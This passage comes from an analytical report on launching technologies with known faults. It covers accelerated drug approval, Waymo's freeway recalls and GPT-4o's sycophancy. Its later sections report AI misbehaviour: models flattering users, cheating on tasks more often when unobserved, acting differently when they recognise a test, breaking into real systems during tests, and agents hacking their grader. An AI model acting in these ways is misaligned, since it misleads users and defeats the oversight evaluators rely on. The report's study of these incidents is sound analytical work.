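### Gans's reply

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the disaster at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology, even if none has. They consider this reasonable because people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" and examines the opposite assumption, "learning by doing". In Gans's model, the chance of noticing a harm during the first period equals the share of possible users who have adopted the technology,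 so people learn nothing if nobody adopts it.

If adoption is reversible, learning by doing is a reason to adopt quickly, sometimes even for a regulator who expects the technology to do more harm than good. Suppose the technology in the example were bad with probability 0.3. It would then lose 2 per period on average, so a regulator who could learn nothing would reject it. A reversible launch would also lose 2 on average in the first period, but it would gain an average of 0.7 × 10 = 7 in the second, because the regulator would keep the technology only if it proved good. The expected net gain is 5.

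Gans finds that partial adoption can be best if adoption is permanent. The best first step in the example, with the original probabilities, is to launch to two-thirds of users, which is worth about 4.7, compared with 4 for launching to everyone and 2 for waiting. So Gans's assumption also supports some caution, though much less than Acemoglu and Lensman's.

The disagreement is about whether people can discover harms before a technology is released, which is likely to depend on the harm. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well where conditions of use are stable, as with drugs and building materials. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. Generative AI, for example, might at first make exams harder to mark and discourage students, but later provide them with personal tuition. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial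 intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, adds misinformation and the replacement of workers to the harms that are hard to assess without deployment. But researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model gives useful help to someone planning a cyberattack, so there is little reason to release the model to find out.

Acemoglu and Lensman concede in their conclusion that early adoption may help people learn, which could justify experiments in a few sectors. The RAND researchers assume a stronger form of learning by doing, in which driverless cars improve through wide use, so use would help to correct faults as well as find them.

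### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem for both approaches. When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows its effects well enough to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

In the two-period example, a technology's reversibility is fixed. Collingridge argued that it declines with use, so the decision depends on whether the fault becomes visible before the technology becomes entrenched. Gans's Oman Observer article, *The right way to regulate AI*, mentions the widespread concern that social media harms children's mental health. The platforms are now so common that there is no simple way to regulate the problem. Gans's paper also cites research on nuclear power, where military needs shaped the early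 choice of reactor design more than safety or efficiency did, and the industry then built on that choice.

The Collingridge dilemma is a better argument for launching new technologies in a way that keeps them easy to change, as Collingridge himself broadly advised, than for holding them back. Gans suggests, for example, that governments fund alternative AI designs even while one design dominates, so that there is something to switch to if the dominant one proves harmful. Some people use the dilemma to argue for delay, but if people can learn a technology's effects only through use, a delay leaves regulators as ignorant as before.

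### What a small trial can miss

A small trial lets people learn from use while committing only a few users to the technology. Suppose regulators in the example launch permanently to a tenth of users and make everyone else wait one period. If the trial is certain to expose a bad technology, it is worth 7.6, almost as much as waiting for perfect research. If the chance of exposing it is only one in ten, as in Gans's model, the trial is worth about 2.7, less than launching to everyone at once. The trial beats a full permanent launch only if its chance of exposing a bad technology is better than one in three.

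A small trial is enough to reveal common faults. If a fault injures one user in 100, a trial of 1,000 people is almost certain to include at least one injury. If it injures one in 10,000, the same trial has a 9.5% chance of including one, and reaching a 95% chance would take about 30,000 people. When faults are this rare, a small trial's chance of including an injury is almost proportional to its size, so Gans's assumption fits rare faults well but is too pessimistic about common ones.

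Even a large trial can miss a fault that takes longer to appear than the trial lasts. When a product causes more of a harm that is already common, as Vioxx did with heart attacks, researchers need a comparison group and enough patients to distinguish the extra cases from chance. Other harms arise only at scale, so a trial of a hundred robotaxis will not show what happens to a city's traffic when most people stop owning cars. A trial in one setting may also be a poor guide to another, as Waymo found when its cars moved onto freeways. Finally, a trial does not protect against a fault whose first visible effect is a catastrophe, which models of when to build superintelligence have to address.

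A trial that finds no fault should reassure people only to the extent that it was likely to expose one if it existed. Suppose the technology has a 20% chance of being bad. If a trial with a 90% chance of exposing the fault finds nothing, the probability that the technology is bad falls to 2.4%. If the trial had only a 10% chance of exposing it, the probability falls only to 18.4%.

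## Are faults accepted at launch corrected afterwards?

The case for an early launch depends heavily on persistence, the time a fault stays in use before someone corrects it. In the first worked example, launching early did less harm if the fault lasted less than 18 years. People who favour early launches usually expect faults to be corrected much sooner, because faults become visible in use and makers then have a reason to fix them.

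The record is mixed. Car and AI companies can update their software everywhere within days, and they have done so when a fault caused public alarm. Faults in drugs have taken years to correct, because finding them requires a trial that the seller may be in no hurry to finish. Companies may also find it hard to remove a fault that customers like.

### Accelerated approval

Since 1992 the FDA has offered accelerated approval to drugs for serious conditions that lack good treatments. A company can qualify by showing that its drug improves a surrogate endpoint, if the FDA considers the change "reasonably likely to predict" a real benefit. The company then has to run a confirmatory trial. If the trial shows a benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If it doesn't, the FDA can withdraw it. Each approval covers one use of a drug, known as an indication, so a drug can lose its approval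 for one cancer and keep it for another.

Accelerated approval puts the argument for accepting a fault into official form, with a plan for correcting it later. More than four in five accelerated approvals from 2010 to 2020 were for cancer drugs, so most of the evidence on how well the plan works is about those drugs.

The evidence for a cancer drug is usually thin when the FDA grants accelerated approval. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) examined the trials behind 133 such approvals that had since been converted to regular approval or withdrawn. The median trial had 130 patients. Two-thirds of the trials had no comparison group, and 84% used response rate, the share of patients whose cancer shrank or went into remission, as the main measure of the drug's effect.

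Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, examined 46 indications given accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, whose makers had all had at least five years to finish a confirmatory trial. According to *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), a summary from the American Association for Cancer Research, only 43% had shown a clinical benefit, meaning that patients lived longer or better, yet the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval. It had therefore converted at least nine of the 46 without evidence of either benefit. Another 15% were still in trials after a median of 6.3 years.

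*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a larger group of approvals, followed until November 2024.

| Study | Approvals covered | Converted to regular approval | Withdrawn | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 46, from 2013 to 2017 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Naci and colleagues | 90, from 2012 to 2020 | 57% | 18% | 26% |
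| Tibau and colleagues | 167, from 1992 to 2022 | 61% | 19% | 20% |

Naci and colleagues studied 90 indications. Trials had shown that the drug extended life for 27 of them and had found no such benefit for 30, and its effect on survival was unknown for the other 33. A drug can be worth taking without extending life if it makes patients feel better, but companies often don't report whether it does. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covers 102 confirmatory trials. Only 35 reported results on quality of life, and 14 of those showed an improvement.

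It is also hard to show that a drug lengthens life in slow-growing cancers, because patients often go on to other treatments that affect how long they live. Some of the unproven drugs may therefore work, but many patients have taken them for years without anyone finding out whether they do.

### Did the early launches save lives anyway?

Naci and colleagues also estimated what patients gained from getting these drugs early instead of waiting for regular approval. Using records from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, they found that about 179,000 patients received the drugs early and together gained about 76,000 years of life.

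That is an average of five months each, but three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, produced 68% of the gains. Nearly half of the patients received drugs that did not extend life in their indication, and in four indications the drugs appear to have shortened it.

On life-years alone, then, accelerated approval did more good than harm. Most of the drugs had not been shown to extend life, but a few very good ones made up for the many poor ones. Defenders of early approval would predict this result, and it is probably the best evidence in their favour from any of the three fields.

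The estimate could be too low or too high. Naci and colleagues assumed that drugs with no survival data did not extend life, which may be too pessimistic. When they could not tell which of several uses a patient was receiving a drug for, they assumed it was the use that extended life, which may be too generous. The estimate reflects side effects only where they shortened lives.

The drugs also cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. American analysts often treat $100,000 to $150,000 as the most that a year of healthy life should cost. At $150,000, the same money would buy about 134,000 years of life, about 75% more than these patients gained. The break-even rule leaves out this cost because it includes harm but not money.

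### How long a useless drug stays on sale

A typical confirmatory trial takes 17 months, but Tibau and colleagues found that approvals that ended in withdrawal lasted a median of 3.8 years. So the trial accounts for well under half of the time a useless drug stays approved, and late starts and slow decisions account for most of the rest.

In a quarter of cases, the company had not begun the confirmatory trial when the FDA approved the drug. The median time to withdrawal in those cases was 7.3 years. This figure comes from a handful of drugs, since there were only 31 withdrawals altogether, but one would expect withdrawal to take longer when the trial starts later.

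These medians probably understate the problem, because they leave out every drug whose status is still undecided. Some have been undecided for much longer than four years.

Decisions also came sooner for drugs that extended life. Naci and colleagues found that conversion or withdrawal took an average of 16 months for breast cancer indications in which the drug extended life and 36 months for those in which it did not. *Factors in Time to Full Approval* reports a similar gap among drugs that the FDA eventually converted, with a median wait of 2.2 years if the trial showed longer survival and 3.7 years if it did not.

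Part of the explanation may be that large benefits show up early in a trial. Incentives probably matter too, since a company with an effective drug wants to prove it and secure a regular approval, while a company with doubts about its drug can keep selling it until the trial ends. Persistence is longest for the drugs that do the least good, so a calculation that used the average persistence for every drug would make early approval look better than it is.

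Tibau and colleagues call the withdrawal process "cumbersome" and note that drugs have stayed on sale for months or years after failing a trial. Nine of the 31 withdrawals happened because the confirmatory data never arrived. Once the FDA converts a drug to regular approval, it has even less power over the company. Cliff told AACR that it is then harder to get further trials finished or to withdraw the drug. Liu and colleagues found that the FDA had converted seven drugs because they shrank tumours, though the confirmatory trials were supposed to provide better evidence than that. It converted another despite a negative trial.

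There are signs that correction is getting faster. Of the 31 withdrawals, 24 took place in the five years before August 2024. Weaker evidence comes from AACR, which reports that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years for drugs approved in 2013 to 3.6 years for those approved in 2017. Some fall was inevitable, because a drug approved in 2017 could not have spent 9.9 years on the market by 2024, when the study appeared. Congress has also given the FDA more power to withdraw drugs when companies do not keep their commitments, according to Medical Xpress (2024).

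Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, shows how a plan to correct faults after launch can fail without anyone breaking the rules. In June 2021 the FDA gave it accelerated approval because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Two large trials had produced conflicting results on whether it slowed the disease, and the FDA's outside advisers had voted overwhelmingly against it. The FDA gave the manufacturer, Biogen, about nine years to complete a confirmatory trial. In 2022 Medicare decided to pay for Aduhelm only for patients in clinical trials, which kept its use low. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial before it could show whether Aduhelm worked.

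### Waymo's cars on freeways

Software is much easier to correct than a drug label. A company that owns its cars can update them all within days or take them off the road within hours. Waymo's trouble with freeways is a good test of how much this helps, because the company, its regulator and the public all knew about the fault.

Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025. In April and May 2026, several of its cars in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. One passenger posted that the cars were "not ready for highways", saying that theirs had driven through cones, swerved around trucks and sped away from the police (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following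 Mishaps, Recall*).

Waymo stopped its freeway service across the country in May, and California imposed restrictions after incidents on 18 May. In June the company recalled nearly 3,900 cars, almost its whole American fleet. By then it had counted at least 13 times that its cars had entered highway work zones (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026). The recall was a software update to help the cars recognise closures and construction. They began to return to freeways on about 29 July, when Holt reported the change (*Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026).

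On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. At about the same time, another appeared to try to get round Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A department spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering places where people were working.

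The order applied only to California, but Waymo paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. It had been offering them in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo told Sataua that the November incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. The ban appeared to still be in force in early December.

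Waymo therefore thought it had corrected the fault, but the fault reappeared after about 14 weeks. The update may have made it rarer, but nobody outside the company can tell, because Waymo has not published how many freeway miles its cars drove before and after the recall. Even a rarer fault could still endanger road workers in closed lanes.

Still, Waymo's record of correction is fairly good. Twice in one year, its freeway service stopped before anyone was hurt, while its city service continued. This is mainly because its cars stay off the freeway until the company shows that its fix works. Under accelerated approval, by contrast, a drug stays on sale while the evidence is pending. A fault will usually last longer if the system stays in use by default, because its maker then loses nothing by delaying.

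A car that favours its passenger would be much harder to correct. When a Waymo drives through a line of cones, there are witnesses and often a video, but if a car habitually passes a few inches too close to cyclists to protect its passenger, each pass looks normal and the fault appears only in statistics about many cars. A company also could not simply take privately owned cars off the road, although it could update their software if the owners or the law allowed it.

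### GPT-4o

OpenAI corrected one fault in its GPT-4o model within days but struggled for months to retire the model. The main source on the correction is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which is unusually frank for a company's account of its own mistake.

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

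The fault had come partly from training. OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers and reinforcing those that score well. The April update added a score based on whether users gave an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so the added score probably weakened the one that had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had liked it. A small trial can therefore miss a common fault if it measures whether people are pleased. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch.

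So far, the case supports iterative deployment. Wide use revealed the fault quickly, OpenAI removed it quickly, and the company improved its tests. But the version it restored also had a reputation for pleasing people, and some users had become fond of it.

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Paying users protested, and the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) said some subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model, and some preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes that style as "complacent, people-pleasing".

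OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. The retirement still drew protests. Fortune (2026) reports that during a live podcast with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the host said thousands of messages about the model were arriving. Altman said that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept".

OpenAI restored a different version of GPT-4o from the one it had withdrawn in April, so the worst of the sycophancy did not return. Users missed more than the sycophancy, and it is reasonable to want a warm or familiar assistant. But warmth is hard to separate from flattery, and OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's users directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more warmth and more control over it. If some of what those users liked was flattery, retiring GPT-4o would not have removed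 all of it.

### How a fault becomes fixed

Users' attachment to a model is one of several things that can make a choice made at launch hard to undo. The people whose harm the break-even rule counts may oppose the correction, even if they would agree on reflection that a flattering model gives bad advice.

Other products can also come to depend on the faulty one. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it left the model available to software developers, who build OpenAI's models into their own products. Business customers could keep using it until 3 April in custom versions of ChatGPT that they had set up for particular tasks, according to an OpenAI help page. Delays like these are sensible, because a sudden change could break a product that people rely on. They also mean that faults tend to last longer in more successful products, as Collingridge's dilemma would suggest.

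Law can have a similar effect. American regulators clear many medical devices on the grounds that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, so a weakness accepted once can become acceptable in later devices. If a court ruled that a passenger-first car was a reasonable design, other carmakers could copy the design with less fear of lawsuits, and a later court would need a reason to depart from the first ruling. Legislatures can change such standards, but by then an industry may have designed its products around them.

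An AI model's faults can also pass more directly to later models, because existing models help to train new ones. OpenAI wrote in its account of the April update that it trains models partly on ideal answers written by people or by "existing models". If an older model tends to flatter, some of the answers its successor learns to imitate may flatter too. Filtering those answers and testing the new model before release should catch faults that developers know how to measure. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in April 2025, so a filter built then might have missed it. The risk is greater if developers also use the older model to judge the answers, since it might rate answers with the same fault as good.

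Developers can still correct faults despite these mechanisms. OpenAI retired GPT-4o, for example, and developers can change their training data. But each mechanism makes faults last longer, and an estimate of how harmful a system is on launch day does not account for any of them.

### Could a fault last for millions of years?

Some writers argue that advanced AI could make certain choices practically permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) make the most detailed case in *AGI and Lock-in*. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do, would make it technically possible to preserve a set of values, and to keep institutions acting on them, for millions and plausibly trillions of years.

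They start from the reasons why no government or ideology has lasted that long. Rulers age and die, and their successors want different things. Subordinates rebel, foreign powers invade, and new technologies or social changes favour new values. Finnveden and colleagues then argue that AGI could remove these sources of change in three steps:

1. Computers can store information and correct copying errors almost perfectly, so an institution could keep an exact and detailed record of its values.
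2. AI systems that share those values could carry them out. They need not age or die, and the institution could check them against stored originals and replace any that had drifted.
3. An institution with enough power could use such systems to prevent rebellion, defend itself against outsiders and survive natural disasters.

The philosopher William MacAskill makes a related argument, partly from history, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Several schools of thought competed in ancient China until the Han dynasty adopted Confucianism, which then shaped Chinese government for about two thousand years. MacAskill worries that whoever controls advanced AI could fix their own values for far longer. Most societies once accepted slavery, so values that seem obviously right today may also contain terrible mistakes. He therefore wants to avoid early commitments and keep many moral views in competition.

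*AGI and Lock-in* mainly claims that such stability is feasible, and treats how likely or desirable it is as separate questions. For an institution to become that stable, AI would have to become capable enough to run and defend it without human help. The AI's builders would have to know how to give it stable goals, or it would have to acquire them by accident. The institution would also need overwhelming power, or the agreement of nearly everyone who could otherwise overthrow it.

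The third condition seems the hardest to meet. If several powers with different values have advanced AI, competition may force each of them to keep changing, much as it does now. Finnveden and colleagues can answer that the strongest powers might agree on a joint institution, but rivals would have to trust one another enough to set up one they could never dismantle.

Another objection is that a perfect record of values does not settle how to apply them. The text of the US constitution has survived for more than two centuries, and people still disagree about what it requires. An institution that could consult an exact simulation of its founders' minds would have an advantage, but the founders might change their minds when faced with new facts.

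Holden Karnofsky considers lock-in a weak point in his argument that this could be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls the original discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and says that no in-depth technical report supported it, only informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* has since filled much of that gap, but its argument is about technology that nobody has built, and no historical evidence could show that an institution would last a million years.

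Even if the argument is right, it does not apply to most faults in today's systems, such as GPT-4o's flattery. A fault would become permanent in this way only if it were present in the goals of an AI system, or of the people controlling it, once nobody could displace them. An earlier fault could become permanent this way only if it survived until then, for example because models passed it on to successors they trained.

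### Slow to fix and impossible to fix

When a fault is only slow to fix, people can still find it, stop the system and replace it. Waymo's construction-zone fault was of this kind, and both the company and its regulator used these abilities. Other faults make it harder for people to find what is wrong, or to stop or replace the system.

Accelerated approval makes it somewhat harder to collect the evidence that would reveal a drug's faults. Once the drug is on sale, patients can get it by prescription, so they have little reason to join a trial that might assign them to the comparison group. Releasing an AI model's weights means that a fault found later can't be corrected by a recall. A model that behaved well in tests and badly elsewhere would be worse still, because people relying on those tests to find its fault would conclude that it was safe.

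In the break-even rule, a slow fault has a large L, and a fault that prevents its own correction has no L. A modest chance of the second kind can make an early launch the worse choice. In the original example, launching three years early prevents 150 deaths, and the fault then causes ten extra deaths a year. Suppose that people usually correct the fault five years after launch, in which case the early launch prevents 130 deaths overall, but that there is some chance nobody can ever correct it.

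| How long people go on using the technology | Chance of a permanent fault at which launching early stops being better |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 14% |
| 1,000 years | 1.3% |
| 1 million years | about 1 in 77,000 |

Something better will almost certainly replace a drug or a car within a century, so only a substantial chance that a fault will be permanent should change the decision. A tiny chance is enough if the technology might govern the distant future. But the last row also shows why many people distrust this kind of reasoning. The decision depends on whether the chance is one in 10,000 or one in a million, and nobody can tell which it is.

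The table is also based on the assumption that waiting removes the risk. If one developer waits and a less careful one launches instead, a worse fault may become permanent. And the better version could have a permanent fault that nobody has noticed yet. A delay reduces the chance of lock-in only if people use the time to find such faults or to make sure they can correct the system after launch.

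## Why do AI companies release models with known alignment faults?

AI companies know about many of a model's faults before they release it because they test for them. They publish much of this evidence in system cards, which accompany new models and describe their abilities, risks and behaviour in tests.

Anthropic is fairly open about the faults it finds in its Claude models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September, reports that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. The test covered agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task on its own, and left out the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds for customers. Three weeks earlier, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". Anthropic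 said recent incidents had made it less certain, but it released the model anyway.

Outsiders also find faults, some much worse than others. On Gray Swan's tracker in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A less faulty version of Gemini 3.8 Flash seems achievable, since Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated far less often.

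These rates depend on the test, and some models now behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt models into cheating. The rate fell to 7% when an added sentence said that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results tentative.

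Anthropic's investigators judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of their audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company did not estimate how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A low rate of cheating may therefore partly reflect the model's ability to spot a test.

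Companies acknowledge such faults when they defend release. Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that a severe, pervasive fault is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also argues that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most of the remaining faults. But if a hidden fault affected everything a model did, Anthropic thinks safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

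Even if all of this is right, it doesn't explain why anyone should accept a small fault instead of waiting for a better model. Companies justify that choice by pointing to what they learn from release, the benefits people would lose by waiting, and what their rivals would do.

### Finding faults through use

OpenAI argues for iterative deployment on the grounds that use reveals faults that testing misses. For example, users exposed the sycophancy of a GPT-4o update within days of its release. The argument is stronger if models behave better when they recognise a test, because test results are then a less reliable guide to how models behave in use.

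But somebody has to notice the fault. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it.

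Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, a break-in from January that had gone unnoticed for about seven months despite a written record of it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

All of this happened in testing, so keeping the models from the public would not have prevented it. A developer can expose outsiders to a model's faults even if it never sells the model. This weakens the case that release is the only dangerous step. The testing also shows that developers can learn a good deal about a model's faults before the public has it.

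The need for iterative deployment is an argument for some kind of release, because developers can't anticipate every situation that real users will create. It is a much weaker argument for releasing a model to everyone on the first day, since a limited trial is enough to reveal common faults and a full release would mostly expose more people to them.

### Claude Mythos

Companies have already shown that they can release a model to a few users first. In April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI initially limited their newest models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of trusted defenders, according to *'It's a hurricane warning'*, a news article on the models' ability to find software vulnerabilities and launch cyberattacks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said that the company had held Mythos back for four months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin,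 2026).

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which The Next Web describes as a version of Mythos that blocks high-risk requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic has kept this arrangement. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

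Releasing a model with restrictions lets most people use it sooner than if Anthropic waited until it could safely remove them. But Anthropic accepts that Fable 5.1's filters block some harmless requests. Keeping a finished model from most customers is also expensive. Willison (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball's argument that companies recoup much of a frontier model's training cost in its first few months on general sale, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay costs them money.

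The arrangement mainly protects against misuse by keeping dangerous abilities from people who might want to use them. It does much less about misalignment, because Fable and Mythos are the same model. For example, a filter that blocks questions about pathogens won't stop the model from cheating on a programming task.

### Urgent benefits

The second reason for release is that people will suffer and die while they wait for the benefits AI could bring, especially in medicine. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Delay also matters to Amodei personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

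If the prediction is even roughly right, delaying AI as a whole could do enormous harm. Delaying one model would do much less, because people can keep using existing models. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* makes this point about a pause in training, which would leave current chatbots running. In the break-even rule, the baseline for a new model is therefore a world that already has the previous model, and nobody has estimated how many more lives the new one would save.

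The medical benefits of a model depend mainly on researchers having access to it. Anthropic already lets vetted biomedical organisations use Mythos, so it could withhold a model from the public and still give it to a laboratory looking for cancer drugs.

New drugs then have to go through trials. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process, and that AI could overwhelm the system with new candidates. A reform that cut two years from that process would save patients about 17 times as much waiting as releasing a model six weeks earlier. Reform doesn't rule out an earlier release, so the six weeks would still matter. But a model's release date is unlikely to be the main thing keeping new drugs from patients.

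The everyday benefits of AI, such as help with work or study, are considerable and require public release, but few people will die because a better assistant arrives a month late. The urgency argument is therefore a strong reason to continue research and give scientists early access, but a weaker reason to sell a faulty model to everyone.

### A less careful rival

Companies also argue that if they held back, someone less careful would lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Anthropic similarly writes in a policy paper that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI.

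The blogger Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points on AI Safety* that safety work takes money and time, which a company can spare only if it has a lead. In Decker's view, if the leading companies paused, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says this did not influence its content.

This reasoning explains why a careful company might want the most capable model, but it supports public release only indirectly. Sales pay for the next round of training, as Ball's argument implies, and a successful company also has more influence over other companies. Amodei calls this second effect the "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become more interested in the practice.

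Amodei admits that leading the field also speeds it up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this makes the strategy a bad trade. Anthropic encourages its rivals to be more careful but also to build superintelligence sooner, and Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

A more direct problem with using rivals to justify public release is that release makes it easier for them to train their own models on a better model's answers, which AI researchers call distillation. A company worried only about a rival catching up might therefore prefer to keep its best model to itself.

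Every developer can also use the argument, since each can believe that it is the careful one. In Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, the physicist Max Tegmark blames the companies for the race, arguing that they resisted regulation for years and now cite the competition that resulted. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that competition with China isn't really a race and isn't worth running as one.

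Modest safety rules may hardly affect the race, even if it is real. Scott Alexander argues in the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that their effect on the American lead is so small that "even the sign is uncertain", because the United States is far ahead in computing power. The argument that delay helps rivals is more convincing against a long halt by one careful company than against a few extra weeks of testing.

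### The pacing debate of 2026

Many people in the industry now want to slow AI development without stopping it. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to develop the means to "pace" automated AI research through international agreements. The think tank IFP assessed their case and found good evidence that AI is getting closer to automating AI research, but much less evidence about how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be.

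In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing independently, explains why pacing might be necessary. He says safe development depends on progress in safety research, the ability to measure risk, and the ability to hold back when the risk is too high. Measuring a danger is of little use to a developer that can't slow down in response.

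Amodei's June essay was mainly about releasing models. He compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

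By September Amodei was more worried about how fast companies were building models. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The incident did little damage, but Amodei feared that equally misaligned agents with greater abilities could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

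The September essay proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Amodei also explained why slowing down was worthwhile now but not in 2023. Researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the earlier models, which were too weak, but current ones are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". An extra year or two could therefore greatly reduce the risk. This argument from option value also gives companies a reason to study their current models closely, which they can do without releasing them.

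In November Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous models before companies used them internally. Another proposal would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve their next models. As Amodei describes it, this rule would restrict research but not sales, so customers might get a model before the company's own capability researchers could use it fully.

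*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period for each model that advances the frontier, and that it delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

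Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead.

### How much would these delays achieve?

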